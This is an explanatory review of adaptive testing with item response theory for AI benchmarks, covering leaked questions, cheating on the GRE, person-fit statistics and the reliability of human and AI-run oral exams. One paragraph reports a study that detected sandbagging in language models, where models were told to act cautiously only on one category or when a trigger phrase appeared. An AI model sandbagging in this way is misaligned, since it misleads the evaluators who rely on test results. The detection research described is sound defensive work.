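*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six sets of harmful requests and related questions. On one of them, AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen questions out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full test, against 0.73 for six random questions. With 38 questions, random selection had almost caught up (0.93 against 0.94). On SafetyBench, random selection eventually did much better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 550 questions, while the adaptive method had reached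 only 0.82 after 3,000. Adaptive selection can evidently do worse than random selection when its statistical model doesn't suit the questions.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

All these calculations assume that a single ability governs the answers. *Zipbench* (2026) gives some support for this within a benchmark. On each of four benchmarks, one ordering of the questions by difficulty fit all 20 models. Every model did well up to some level of difficulty, which varied by model, and badly beyond it. But these results are averages over questions of similar difficulty, so they could hide a small group of questions on which one model performs quite differently.

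The assumption of a single ability can fail badly across benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues tried to fit one ability to all six of their benchmarks. During training, one model, Amber-6.7B, got worse at TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but its estimated overall ability went up. They therefore gave each benchmark a separate scale. Spagliardi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about safety, since a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be easy to trick.

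Another assumption is that, for a candidate of a given ability, success on one question doesn't make success on another more likely. Two questions built from the same template can violate this. If a test reaches a total information of 16 with 16 questions, but the questions are really eight pairs of near-duplicates, the true total is closer to 8 and the standard error is 0.35 instead of 0.25. Li and colleagues found few such links, with between 0.2% and 2.1% of question pairs exceeding a common threshold, depending on the benchmark. The assumption also excludes most of what a live examiner does, because a follow-up question is deliberately linked to the candidate's last answer.

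The models used for calibration should also be independent of one another, which is harder to arrange. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that testers often have only tens or hundreds of different models, far fewer than the number of people in a large human calibration. Asking the same model again reduces random noise but doesn't add a new test-taker. Many models are also closely related. Li and colleagues' thousands of models include 321 from the Mixtral family, while Hofmann and colleagues kept only 102 models, partly because they excluded modified versions of other models.

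If the calibration is imprecise, the program will make the errors worse by choosing the questions with the highest estimated discrimination. Some of those estimates will be high by chance, so the test will be less precise than its standard error indicates.

Finally, a question's difficulty has to stay the same for new kinds of model. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions. They calibrated the questions on models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later ones. The average error rose from 0.08–0.12, depending on the stopping rule, to 0.13–0.16. When they left the Mixtral family out of calibration and tested it afterwards, the error hardly changed. These results are fairly reassuring, but all the models came from the same leaderboard and were released within a few years of each other.

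Balkır and colleagues' results suggest that adaptive tests may rank unfamiliar models more accurately than short fixed tests do. They calibrated on three families of models and tested one model from each of three others. The adaptive method's average rank correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed set of informative questions. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly the reverse of the correct order. With only three models to rank, though, a couple of swaps can change the correlation from perfect to very poor.

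Models much stronger than those used for calibration pose a different problem. Hofmann and colleagues note that the questions every calibration model got wrong all get the same maximum difficulty, because the calibration results give no basis for ranking them. A much stronger model will quickly reach these questions, and the program then has no way to choose among them. In the medical study, the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, but the best model had an ability of 2.25. The program needed 73 questions to measure that model and only 23 for some of the weaker ones.

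Testers can recalibrate the question bank as new models appear, but they need results from many models to do it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new test, or one for a critical safety risk, may have no calibrated bank.

### What does a precise score show about understanding?

Most of these studies count an adaptive test as accurate if it gives nearly the same result as the full question bank. That is the right standard for a shorter version of a test, but using it means assuming that the full test measures the right thing. Balkır and colleagues state that their experiments don't address whether a benchmark reflects models' true abilities.

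If a question bank contained only requests for definitions, an adaptive test drawn from it would give high scores with small standard errors to the models in the potemkin experiment, which could define concepts but often couldn't use them. These scores would closely match scores from the full bank, but they couldn't reveal the gap because no question in the bank requires using a concept.

The safety result shows that a test can rank models well without examining them thoroughly. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six questions can test at most six of them. Those six questions put models in nearly the right order because models that do well in one category tend to do well in others. But they can't show whether a particular model has a dangerous weakness in one of the at least 308 categories left untested.

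A better check is to compare the adaptive scores with performance on a different kind of task. Zheng and colleagues did this for 34 of their models, using 141 open-ended medical questions. The correlation with the adaptive scores was 0.83, so the multiple-choice test measured more than skill at picking options. But the models ranged from tiny ones to some of the best then available, and scores on almost any two tests of knowledge would correlate fairly well across such a mixed group. The correlation is weaker evidence of whether a particular high-scoring model can use what it knows.

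A question bank could include several kinds of task for each concept. Li and colleagues recommend requiring the program to cover a range of content instead of always choosing the most informative question. A single score could still hide the fact that a model defines concepts well but applies them badly, so each kind of task would need its own ability scale. If the tasks were definitions, classification, production and editing, a standard error of 0.25 on every scale would take 64 ideal questions, 16 for each kind, instead of 16 in total.

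## Does adaptive testing catch memorized answers?

An AI model may already have seen some of the questions in an adaptive test's bank, and choosing among them adaptively doesn't make them new. It can even cause the test to overestimate the model's ability by more, because each memorized answer raises the ability estimate and brings a harder question, where memorization helps most.

### How far memorized answers raise the estimate

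Suppose that every question has a discrimination of 1 and that nobody can guess an answer. A candidate of average ability (θ = 0) has memorized the answers to a random third of the bank. Faced with a question of difficulty *b*, the candidate either remembers the answer or has to work it out, which succeeds with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(b)). The overall chance of a right answer is

1/3 + (2/3)P

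Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulate leaked questions with a formula of the same form.

The program looks for questions that someone with the estimated ability would get right half the time, so the estimate settles where the candidate gets exactly half of them right:

1. 1/3 + (2/3)P = 1/2
2. P = 1/4
3. exp(b) = 3
4. b = ln 3, or about 1.10

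The estimate therefore settles at 1.10. On a fixed test where every question has *b* = 0, the same candidate would get 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3 of the answers right. That score corresponds to an ability of ln 2, or about 0.69. If abilities follow a bell curve, this average candidate would appear better than 76% of people on the fixed test and 86% on the adaptive test.

For a memorized share *m*, the adaptive estimate is −ln(1 − 2m) and the fixed one is ln((1 + m) / (1 − m)).

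| Share of the bank memorized | Adaptive estimate | Fixed estimate (all *b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One third | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 45% | 2.30 | 0.97 |
| 50% | Climbs to the top of the bank | 1.10 |

A candidate who has memorized half the question bank gets more than half the answers right at every level of difficulty, so the adaptive test's estimate never settles. Small leaks do little harm to either adaptive or fixed tests. *Simulating the Use of Disclosed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Stocking, Ward and Potenza, 1997) fits this. Its simulations assumed that candidates always answer published questions correctly, and under some designs the effect on scores was negligible.

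The extra error comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than from adaptation itself. A fixed test of only *b* = 2 questions would put the candidate at 1.65, higher than the adaptive test does. But the adaptive test moves towards the questions on which memory helps most, while a fixed test stays at the difficulty its writer chose.

The candidate's true ability is more than four standard errors below the final estimate, but the adaptive program's report would not show this. After 64 questions near that estimate, the standard error is 0.25 and about half the answers are right, both as expected for an honest candidate with an ability of 1.10.

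The calculation assumes that the candidate answers every memorized question correctly, that the leak affects every level of difficulty equally, and that the bank has enough questions at each level for the estimate to settle. It also ignores the starting curve, which would lower the estimate slightly. If only easy questions had leaked, an adaptive test would soon move past them. Guessing narrows the gap between the two tests. If a candidate can guess one answer in four, Liu and colleagues' formula sets the adaptive program's target success rate at 68% instead of 50%. The adaptive estimate then settles at about 0.86, while the fixed test still gives 0.69.

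Finally, the calculation assumes that testers calibrated the questions before the leak. If the candidates used for calibration had also memorized the answers, the questions would look easier than they are, and a right answer would raise the estimate less. This may well have happened with item banks built from public benchmarks and calibrated on public models.

### Why the best questions leak first

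If an adaptive test starts every candidate at the same ability estimate and always picks the most informative question, everyone gets the same first question. The second question depends only on whether the first answer was right, so there are at most two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and so on. The first five questions come from a set of at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31, however large the question bank is. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, explains that the most discriminating questions come up most often and so are the most likely to become known.

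The Educational Testing Service (ETS) learned this from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require. The paper version had new questions each time and took place four times a year, while ETS offered the computerized adaptive version almost every day and reused its questions. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the adaptive test once each and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that 20 employees collected 70% to 80% of the questions within a few weeks. (The number was 22 according to Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*.)

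ETS's president, Nancy Cole, pointed out at the time that the test adapted to each student, which was meant to keep students from all seeing the same questions. According to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group that opposes standardized tests, Cole later acknowledged in a deposition that the tests Kaplan's employees took had overlapped heavily.

ETS suspended the computerized GRE for the last week of December 1994 and resumed it on 3 January 1995. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reports that ETS said it had no evidence of students cheating this way. ETS also sued Kaplan, which agreed in January 1998 to pay $150,000 and not to memorize and reproduce ETS's questions again.

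Students later exploited the weakness. *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on the website of CERNET, China's education and research network, includes the ETS press release of 6 August 2002. ETS had found Chinese and Korean websites with live GRE questions and answers that test-takers had memorized. From 1 October it replaced the computerized test with a paper one in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea. Average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). ETS had checked more than 40 countries and found suspicious rises only in this region. It investigated partly because graduate deans had complained about students whose English was much worse than expected from their scores.

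These episodes show that adaptation did not protect the questions, but not that a fixed test would have done better under the same conditions. The paper test was fixed, but ETS also retired its questions after use. If ETS had reused a fixed test six days a week, it would have leaked faster than the adaptive one, since every test-taker would have seen all of it. Times Higher Education reported that ETS later planned a GRE that would give every student the same exam and use each question only once, largely because of the cheating. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, ETS did not switch immediately because it could not guarantee everyone access to the new internet-based test.

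For AI models, exposure of test questions matters mainly when the question bank is private, because a public benchmark is already online in full. An adaptive test reveals far fewer private questions to a commercial model's developer than a fixed test does, but it tends to ask every strong model the same hard ones.

### Limiting and rotating the questions

The simplest defence is to choose questions partly at random. One early scheme chose among the four best questions with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. ATLAS, the adaptive test for language models, picks at random from the five most informative questions, though Li and colleagues do this for a different reason, to keep the test from relying too heavily on particular types of question. Random choice spreads use across more questions, but Kelly notes that the most popular ones still come up too often. It also doesn't help against a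 candidate who has already memorized a random third of the bank, since on average a third of the top five questions will be familiar.

The Sympson-Hetter method limits how often each question appears. The tester sets a maximum, say 20% of all tests, and gives each question a number *k* between 0 and 1. When the program selects a question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and asks the question only if that number is below *k*. If the program would select a question for 80% of candidates, *k* has to be 0.25, because 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. Testers find the values of *k* by simulating the test repeatedly, since holding back one question makes the program select others more often.

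Limiting how often a question is used overall can still leave one group of test-takers seeing it too often. Kelly describes a simulation in which a very hard question appeared in 20% of all tests but in nearly 100% of those taken by high-ability candidates. A later version of the method therefore sets a separate limit for each level of ability. ETS was using that version for the GRE by 1999, but the questions still ended up on websites.

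Suppose that 20 people take a test to steal its questions, and that each has an independent 20% chance of seeing a particular question. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Even if each remembers only a quarter of the questions they see, the chance that at least one of them brings it back is about 64%. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) compared three adaptive methods in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. The method that chose the most informative question and applied Sympson-Hetter limits was the most vulnerable to organized theft. The damage was worst when the thieves took the test soon after a set of questions came into use.

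Rotating the question bank limits how long stolen questions stay useful. Adaptive testing also helps testers detect leaks. The program gives each question mainly to candidates of matching ability, so the success rate on that question should stay roughly constant, and a steady rise suggests that people have learned the answer. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of organized theft, with 500 test-takers a day, this check caught at least 94% of the stolen questions. When knowledge spread slowly, though, detection took 17 days on average, and by then 58% of new test-takers would have known the answer.

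Liu and colleagues also applied the check to a real adaptive test that changed its questions every ten days. The check flagged 32 of 2,905 questions, and they concluded that the test was fairly secure. But a check with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 145 questions by chance. The lower count suggests that the check flags too few questions when it has so few days of data, so it could have missed real leaks. It would be even less useful for AI models, because an evaluator doesn't see hundreds of new models a day.

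### Odd patterns of answers

Person-fit statistics are used to detect memorization from a candidate's answers. Someone who has memorized scattered answers may get hard questions right and miss easy ones. In this example, two candidates take the same six questions, all with a discrimination of 1. Each gets three right, so both have an estimated ability of 0.

| Difficulty *b* | Chance of a right answer at θ = 0 | Ordinary candidate | Suspicious candidate |
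|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | Right | Right |
| −2 | 88% | Right | Wrong |
| −1 | 73% | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 27% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | 12% | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 5% | Wrong | Right |

Multiplying the chances of the six outcomes gives a probability of 38% for the ordinary pattern and about 1 in 7,900 for the suspicious one. A common statistic, l_z, puts this on a standard scale:

l_z = (log-probability of the pattern − its expected value) / its standard deviation

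The ordinary candidate gets 0.9 and the suspicious one −4.7. A strongly negative value means the answers fit the estimated ability badly. Six questions are too few to justify an accusation, but the same calculation works for hundreds of questions.

Looking for odd patterns of right and wrong answers doesn't work well on adaptive tests, because they avoid questions that are very easy or very hard for the candidate. If the chance of a right answer were exactly half on every question, every pattern would be equally likely, so none would look odd. Meijer and van Krimpen-Stoop (2006) found in *Exploring new methods to detect person misfit in CAT* that the usual distributions of the statistics for detecting odd patterns don't apply to adaptive tests, and they proposed new statistics.

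A tester could also add questions that the adaptive program would never choose. The candidate who has memorized a third of the bank has an estimated ability of 1.10. Someone with that ability should get about 4 of 30 questions right at difficulty *b* = 3, but this candidate would get about 11 right if the questions came from the leaked bank. On new questions, the candidate would get only one or two right, which would also contradict the estimate because it is fewer than expected.

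Honest people can also produce odd answer patterns, because of language difficulties, carelessness, fatigue or isolated areas of knowledge (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016, *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*). The same paper describes a detector that caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 3% of honest test-takers when 15 of 28 questions had leaked. If 1 in 100 test-takers cheats, this detector would flag 80 cheats and 297 honest people out of 10,000. Contamination is probably much more common among AI models than cheating is among people, which would make a flag more convincing. But outsiders rarely know which questions a model has seen, and LSAC's *Test Security* reports that uncertainty about which questions had leaked harmed detection most in a comparison of eight detectors.

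### Have researchers tried this on language models?

Nobody appears to have published a study that uses person-fit statistics to find memorized benchmark answers. In the closest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They told models to be as cautious as possible, in some runs only on one category of harmful request or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The person-fit statistic l_z caught at least 80% of these selective cases, with a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models. To detect models that were more cautious on every question, they had to compare each model with its own past ability estimates.

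Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, test for memorization directly by comparing each question with a paraphrase instead of looking for odd patterns across questions. They first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for a clean version of the same model. Two models trained only on legitimate practice material had no such advantage (−1.2 points). The method missed models trained on the paraphrases, but comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions detected them.

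Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models from 2024 or earlier, once by the originals and once by the paraphrases. The rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises most models' scores about equally. The small differences could also mean that the models had memorized little, or that they remembered the answers well enough to recognize them when reworded.

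Memorized answers are harder to detect because researchers lack models that have not seen the test questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied item response theory to 12 models and 11 benchmarks and listed contamination among the benchmarks' flaws. Xiao and Cheng examined the same data and found that for 9 of the 11 benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions in training. A person-fit check calibrated on such models may treat memorization as normal.

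Researchers could try person-fit statistics, which detect unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, on the deliberately contaminated models, because those models' answers to individual questions are public. But a model that has memorized a whole benchmark may get nearly everything right, which is not an unusual pattern. For a proper test, researchers would have to train models on only part of a benchmark and check whether the statistics identify them.

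## How reliable are oral examinations of people?

A computerized adaptive test chooses questions based only on whether earlier answers were right or wrong. In an oral examination, or viva, the examiner can also respond to what the candidate said, so memorized answers are less likely to be enough. Medical colleges have examined doctors this way for generations, and researchers who studied the marks in detail found that the result of a short oral depends a great deal on who asks the questions and which cases come up.

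Two examiners may give the same oral performance different marks, or the candidate may happen to get a case they know well. Examiners may also reward something they did not mean to test, such as a confident manner. Adding examiners reduces the effect of a strict or lenient one, and adding cases reduces the effect of luck, but neither helps if every examiner rewards confidence.

### Do two examiners give the same mark?

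*Inter-examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations* (Oyebode, George and colleagues, 2007) studied an exam for membership of the Royal College of Psychiatrists. Each candidate assessed a real patient and also took a structured oral on how to manage patients' problems. In both parts, two examiners each gave a mark from 1 to 10 before discussing the candidate, with 5 as the pass mark. The data cover 1,546 candidates and 773 pairs of examiners in 2003 and 2004.

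The study measured agreement with kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the examiners agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. For exact marks, kappa was about 0.51 in both parts. For pass-or-fail decisions, it was 0.79 in the patient assessment and 0.80 in the oral. Exact agreement is a strict standard on a ten-point scale, because a 6 and a 7 count as a disagreement just as a 2 and a 9 do.

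Agreement was a little lower in *Consistency, Inter-rater Reliability, and Validity of 441 Consecutive Mock Oral Examinations*, which covers practice orals taken by 190 anaesthesiology residents at one institution between 1989 and 1993. Examiners agreed on pass or fail 84% of the time, so they disagreed on about one exam in six. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.68, which matches the 84% figure if examiners would agree half the time by chance: (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

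These numbers measure how closely two people agree when they mark the same conversation. They can't show whether the candidate would have passed with a different patient or with examiners who asked other questions.

### Strict and lenient examiners

Some examiners are consistently stricter than others. Medical educators call the strict ones hawks and the lenient ones doves. Comparing average marks is not a fair way to identify them, because one examiner may have met weaker candidates or harder cases. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, separated these influences with a many-facet Rasch model:

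log(P / (1 − P)) = C − T − M − E

Here *P* is the chance of getting a particular mark, *C* is the candidate's ability, *T* the difficulty of the task, *M* the difficulty of reaching that mark, and *E* the examiner's severity. This is the item response model from computerized testing, with every discrimination set to 1 and terms added for the mark and the examiner.

The model can estimate severity because examiners work in changing pairs. If examiner A marks the same performances lower than B does, and B marks lower than C does, then A is probably stricter than C, even if A and C have never examined together. This works only if a chain of shared colleagues links the examiners being compared. If two exam centres never exchange examiners, nobody can tell whether one centre has stricter examiners or weaker candidates.

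McManus and colleagues applied the model to 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners in a British exam for physicians, in which candidates examine and talk to patients at five stations. Of the variance that the model attributed to candidates, examiners and stations, about 87% came from differences between candidates, 12% from differences between examiners, and 1% from differences between stations. Correcting the marks for examiners' severity would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. The effect was small partly because each candidate met ten examiners.

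*Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result in a purely oral exam, the European diploma in anaesthesiology. Between 2021 and 2023, 2,905 candidates each took four 25-minute vivas, with a different pair of examiners each time. The standard deviation was 0.42 for examiners' leniency and 1.13 for candidates' ability. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so candidates account for about seven times as much variance as examiners, and examiners account for about 12% of the two combined, as in the British exam. The paper concludes that candidates account for only about three times as much variance, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

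A difference of this size matters when there is only one examiner. A candidate who has an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks from an average examiner has a 40% chance with an examiner who is one standard deviation stricter and a 60% chance with one who is one standard deviation more lenient. Averaging over eight examiners reduces the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.42/√8, or about 0.15. The problem is much worse in some exams. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a test of communication skills in which examiners' severity explained 44% of the variation in marks and students' ability only 10.3%.

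A correction for severity can adjust the marks of an examiner who asks everyone harder questions. But if an examiner saves the hard follow-ups for strong candidates, as can happen in adaptive questioning, no single number for severity can make the marks comparable.

### How long does an oral examination need to be?

Even if examiners agreed perfectly, a candidate's score would still depend partly on which case they happened to be given. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010), a review of decades of research, reports that a candidate's performance on one medical case poorly predicts performance on another, even within the same field. The review found this with practically every method of assessment, and it estimates that a minimally reliable score takes at least three to four hours of testing.

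van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, compared methods by testing time. Reliability here is roughly the correlation to expect between marks on two equivalent exams, and testers often treat 0.80 as the minimum. If the reliability of one hour of testing is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of *k* hours:

reliability of k hours = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

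If a one-hour oral has a reliability of 0.50, the formula predicts a reliability of (2 × 0.50) / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67 for two hours and (4 × 0.50) / (1 + 3 × 0.50) = 0.80 for four hours. The table compares the formula's predictions with the published values.

| Testing time | Oral, published | Oral, formula | Multiple choice, published | Multiple choice, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
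| 2 hours | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 4 hours | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 8 hours | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The published 0.93 for four hours of multiple choice is probably a misprint. It is the same as the value for eight hours, and van der Vleuten (2018), in *The assessment of Profesional Competence*, lists 0.87. Others have repeated the 0.93, including Bax (2014) in the talk *Oral Exams*. At 0.87, multiple choice is still more reliable than an oral of the same length, but not by much. The formula implies that multiple choice reaches 0.80 in about two and a half hours, while an oral takes four.

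Most orals are far shorter than that. By the same formula, a 20-minute oral of this kind would have a reliability of only 0.25. Even 0.50 is low for an important decision. If half the candidates pass and marks follow a bell curve, a third of candidates would get the opposite result on an equivalent exam when reliability is 0.50, and a fifth would when it is 0.80.

van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading the comparison too strictly, because each method's values come from a single study and the designs differ. The formula also assumes that each added hour brings new cases and new examiners. The 2018 table credits the oral results to a 1987 study by David Swanson, which shows how much this matters. According to Davis and Karunathilake, in *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems*, Swanson found a reliability of 0.45 when one examiner asked about four cases,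 but 0.69 when a different examiner took each case. With eight cases and eight examiners, it was 0.82. A tester with two examiners may therefore do better to have them question the candidate separately, on different cases, than to put both in the same room.

Some short orals are much more reliable than the table suggests. Davis and Karunathilake cite an estimate for British general practitioners in which one 20-minute oral had a reliability of 0.7 for pass or fail, and four orals with different examiners reached 0.9. The formula predicts that increase from 0.7, but 0.7 is already far higher than 0.25. So the table is better evidence of how reliability grows than of how reliable any particular exam will be.

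### What does structure add, and what does it remove?

In a structured oral, the examiners agree beforehand on the cases, the questions and the criteria for a good answer. This leaves them less room to dwell on favourite topics or help one candidate more than another.

*Effectiveness of the Structured and Conventional Methods of Viva Examination* (Anbarasi, Karunakaran and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 studies of medical and dental students and pooled the marks from eight of them. The average marks in structured and conventional vivas differed by only 0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.99 to 1.92). One format could rank students almost at random and still have the same average mark as the other, so this result doesn't show that they are equally good. Only two of the 18 studies were randomized, and 17 were single-institution studies.

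Two of the reviewed studies are more relevant. In a biochemistry exam with 50 students, agreement between examiners was 0.88 in the structured oral and 0.32 in the conventional one. In a pathology exam with 120 students, marks on the structured oral correlated at 0.52 with marks on a multiple-choice test, and marks on the unstructured oral at 0.22. The higher correlation could mean that the structured marks were less noisy, or that structuring the oral made it more like a written test.

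*Standardized Oral Examinations*, a guide for exam boards from Measurement Research Associates, warns that asking everyone the same questions may turn an oral exam into a spoken test of recall. Suppose a candidate says that a ray leaves a sheet of glass parallel to its original path "because the glass is clear". An examiner who can choose the next question could ask what would happen with a clear prism. An examiner who must read out the next question on a list can mark the explanation wrong but can't find out what the candidate was thinking.

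Examiners can keep some of that freedom and still give comparable marks. Measurement Research Associates describe marking everyone on the same skills, such as diagnosis and treatment, even when the cases differ. They also describe an examiner who tells a candidate the correct diagnosis after a mistake and then marks the treatment separately, so that the first error doesn't affect the second mark. An exam could also fix its opening problems and marking criteria but let examiners choose the follow-up questions.

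Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that standardization matters less than breadth. Medical schools introduced a highly standardized practical exam, in which students rotate through short stations, to replace subjective orals and ratings. Its reliability was 0.54 after one hour and 0.82 after four, about the same as that of an oral of equal length. They attribute this reliability to the many cases and examiners each student met.

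### Confidence, speech and dress

Using more cases and examiners can make a mark more repeatable even if the mark partly measures the wrong thing. Davis and Karunathilake cite three studies in which viva marks correlated with personality scores, and two in which candidates' verbal style and dress influenced marks. An analysis of the language used in an exam for British general practitioners suggested that candidates from ethnic minorities and those trained abroad might face hidden difficulties.

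Bax describes a study in which six consultant psychiatrists assessed vivas by 40 medical students. Marks did not depend mainly on what the students said, and were related to how confident the students seemed. The examiners also agreed poorly with one another. The study was small, however, and confidence can be a fair clue to knowledge, since people tend to speak more confidently about subjects they know. In the anaesthesiology practice orals, results were associated with residents' anxiety, but also with their preparation and length of training.

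High agreement between examiners doesn't rule out this problem, because two examiners who both mistake fluency for knowledge will give similar marks, which raises kappa. Marking each skill separately may not help much either, because of the halo effect. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes this effect as a general impression that affects every later rating.

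A better safeguard is to compare oral marks with something that fluency can't affect, such as whether the candidate solves a new problem correctly. This matters even more for language models, because they can write fluently about things they get wrong.

### Do orals measure something that written tests miss?

Supporters of oral exams say these exams probe reasoning and depth of knowledge. Davis and Karunathilake found a few studies that support this. One used factor analysis, which looks for groups of marks that rise and fall together, and concluded that an oral exam in psychiatry measured students' ability to formulate and communicate ideas. Another used regression and concluded that oral exams captured parts of clinical competence such as problem-solving.

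Some studies cast doubt on oral exams. One at Harvard Medical School failed to show that they reliably and validly measured problem-solving or decision-making. Three others found that examiners mostly asked for facts. In one of these, on American specialty exams, Christine McGuire concluded in 1966 that the orals measured how quickly candidates could recall isolated pieces of knowledge under stress. Most American medical boards gave up oral exams around 1970 because they seemed to add little.

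These findings show that examiners often didn't follow up when they could have, so they don't establish that follow-ups are useless. Van der Vleuten and colleagues raise the more basic objection that what a test measures depends mainly on the task and much less on the answer format. For example, scores on elaborate written patient cases correlated strongly with multiple-choice scores. If that holds generally, a written question about a tilted prism will reveal more than an oral question about the definition of refraction.

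Correlations between oral and written marks are hard to interpret, because unreliable marks correlate weakly even when they measure the same ability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

In the anaesthesiology study, oral marks had a correlation of 0.47 with written exam marks. If the oral's reliability were 0.50 and the written exam's 0.90, the highest correlation to expect would be √(0.50 × 0.90), or 0.67. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation would then be 0.47 / 0.67, or about 0.70. The oral may therefore measure something the written exam doesn't, but that could be clinical judgement or just composure.

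### Oral examinations run by AI

Oral exams are returning because AI can write students' homework. WHYY's *Perfect homework, blank stares* reports that several types of oral assessment are becoming more common at New York University. The obstacle is staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a programming course with 628 students, where 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving each student two five-minute orals. Several universities have therefore tried AI examiners.

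Sarne and colleagues built one for an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. It asks three questions about specific lines of the student's own program and makes them easier or harder depending on the answers. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reports a trial of a typed exam in a small course on AI at the University of Illinois. The table compares these with the voice system that Ipeirotis and Rizakos used at New York University.

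| | New York | Bar-Ilan | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 247 | 11 |
| Format | Spoken, 22 to 30 minutes on average | Typed, up to 16 minutes (19 with extra time) | Typed, typically 19 to 30 minutes |
| AI cost per exam | About $3.40 for 30 minutes at full voice prices | At most $1.37 | Typically $0.27 |
| Consistency of grading | 0.52 and 0.65 between three AI graders | 0.98 when the same AI regraded a transcript | 35% exact matches with a second AI grader |

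(The measures of consistency differ, so they aren't directly comparable.)

In New York, three language models graded each transcript independently, then read one another's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in one cohort and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the other, on a scale where 0.80 or above is commonly considered good. The initial figures are the fair comparison with human examiners who mark before conferring, as the psychiatrists did. Like human examiners, the models also differed in leniency. In the first cohort, Gemini's initial scores averaged 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude's.

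The first version of the system had several faults as an examiner. It asked two or more questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, though a software check later cut that share to 11%. It interrupted students who were silently thinking. When students asked it to repeat a question, it often changed the meaning by rewording it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had told it to pick one of eight business cases at random, but in one week it picked the same case in six of seven exams, so students could have told one another which case to expect. The researchers fixed this by using ordinary code to make the random choice.

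Of the students who answered a survey, 70% in the first cohort and 66% in the second said that the exam tested their actual understanding. Some thought it was unfair that the questions adapted to each student, because they wanted the same difficulty for everyone.

Challen and Zilles first tested their system on simulated students, played by a language model. A model told to act ignorant about a real topic may reveal what it knows, so they invented a scientific procedure and told each simulated student a different amount about it, from every detail to nothing. All 11 simulated students got the intended grades. When real students took the exam, the system gave the top grade in 20 of 40 graded attempts, but a different model that reread the transcripts gave it in only 2. The main reason was that the examiner had given too much credit for points that students made only when its detailed questions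 prompted them. Challen and Zilles then simulated a student who knew everything but volunteered nothing, and the system gave that student the top grade too, against the marking rules.

Human graders didn't settle which grades were right. Challen and Zilles each regraded the same ten transcripts without seeing the AI's grades, and they agreed on only six grades. Their disagreement fell by half when they combined the grades for the parts of each exam in the same way. The rest came from how strictly each discounted answers that the examiner had prompted, which is a problem for any examiner who gives hints.

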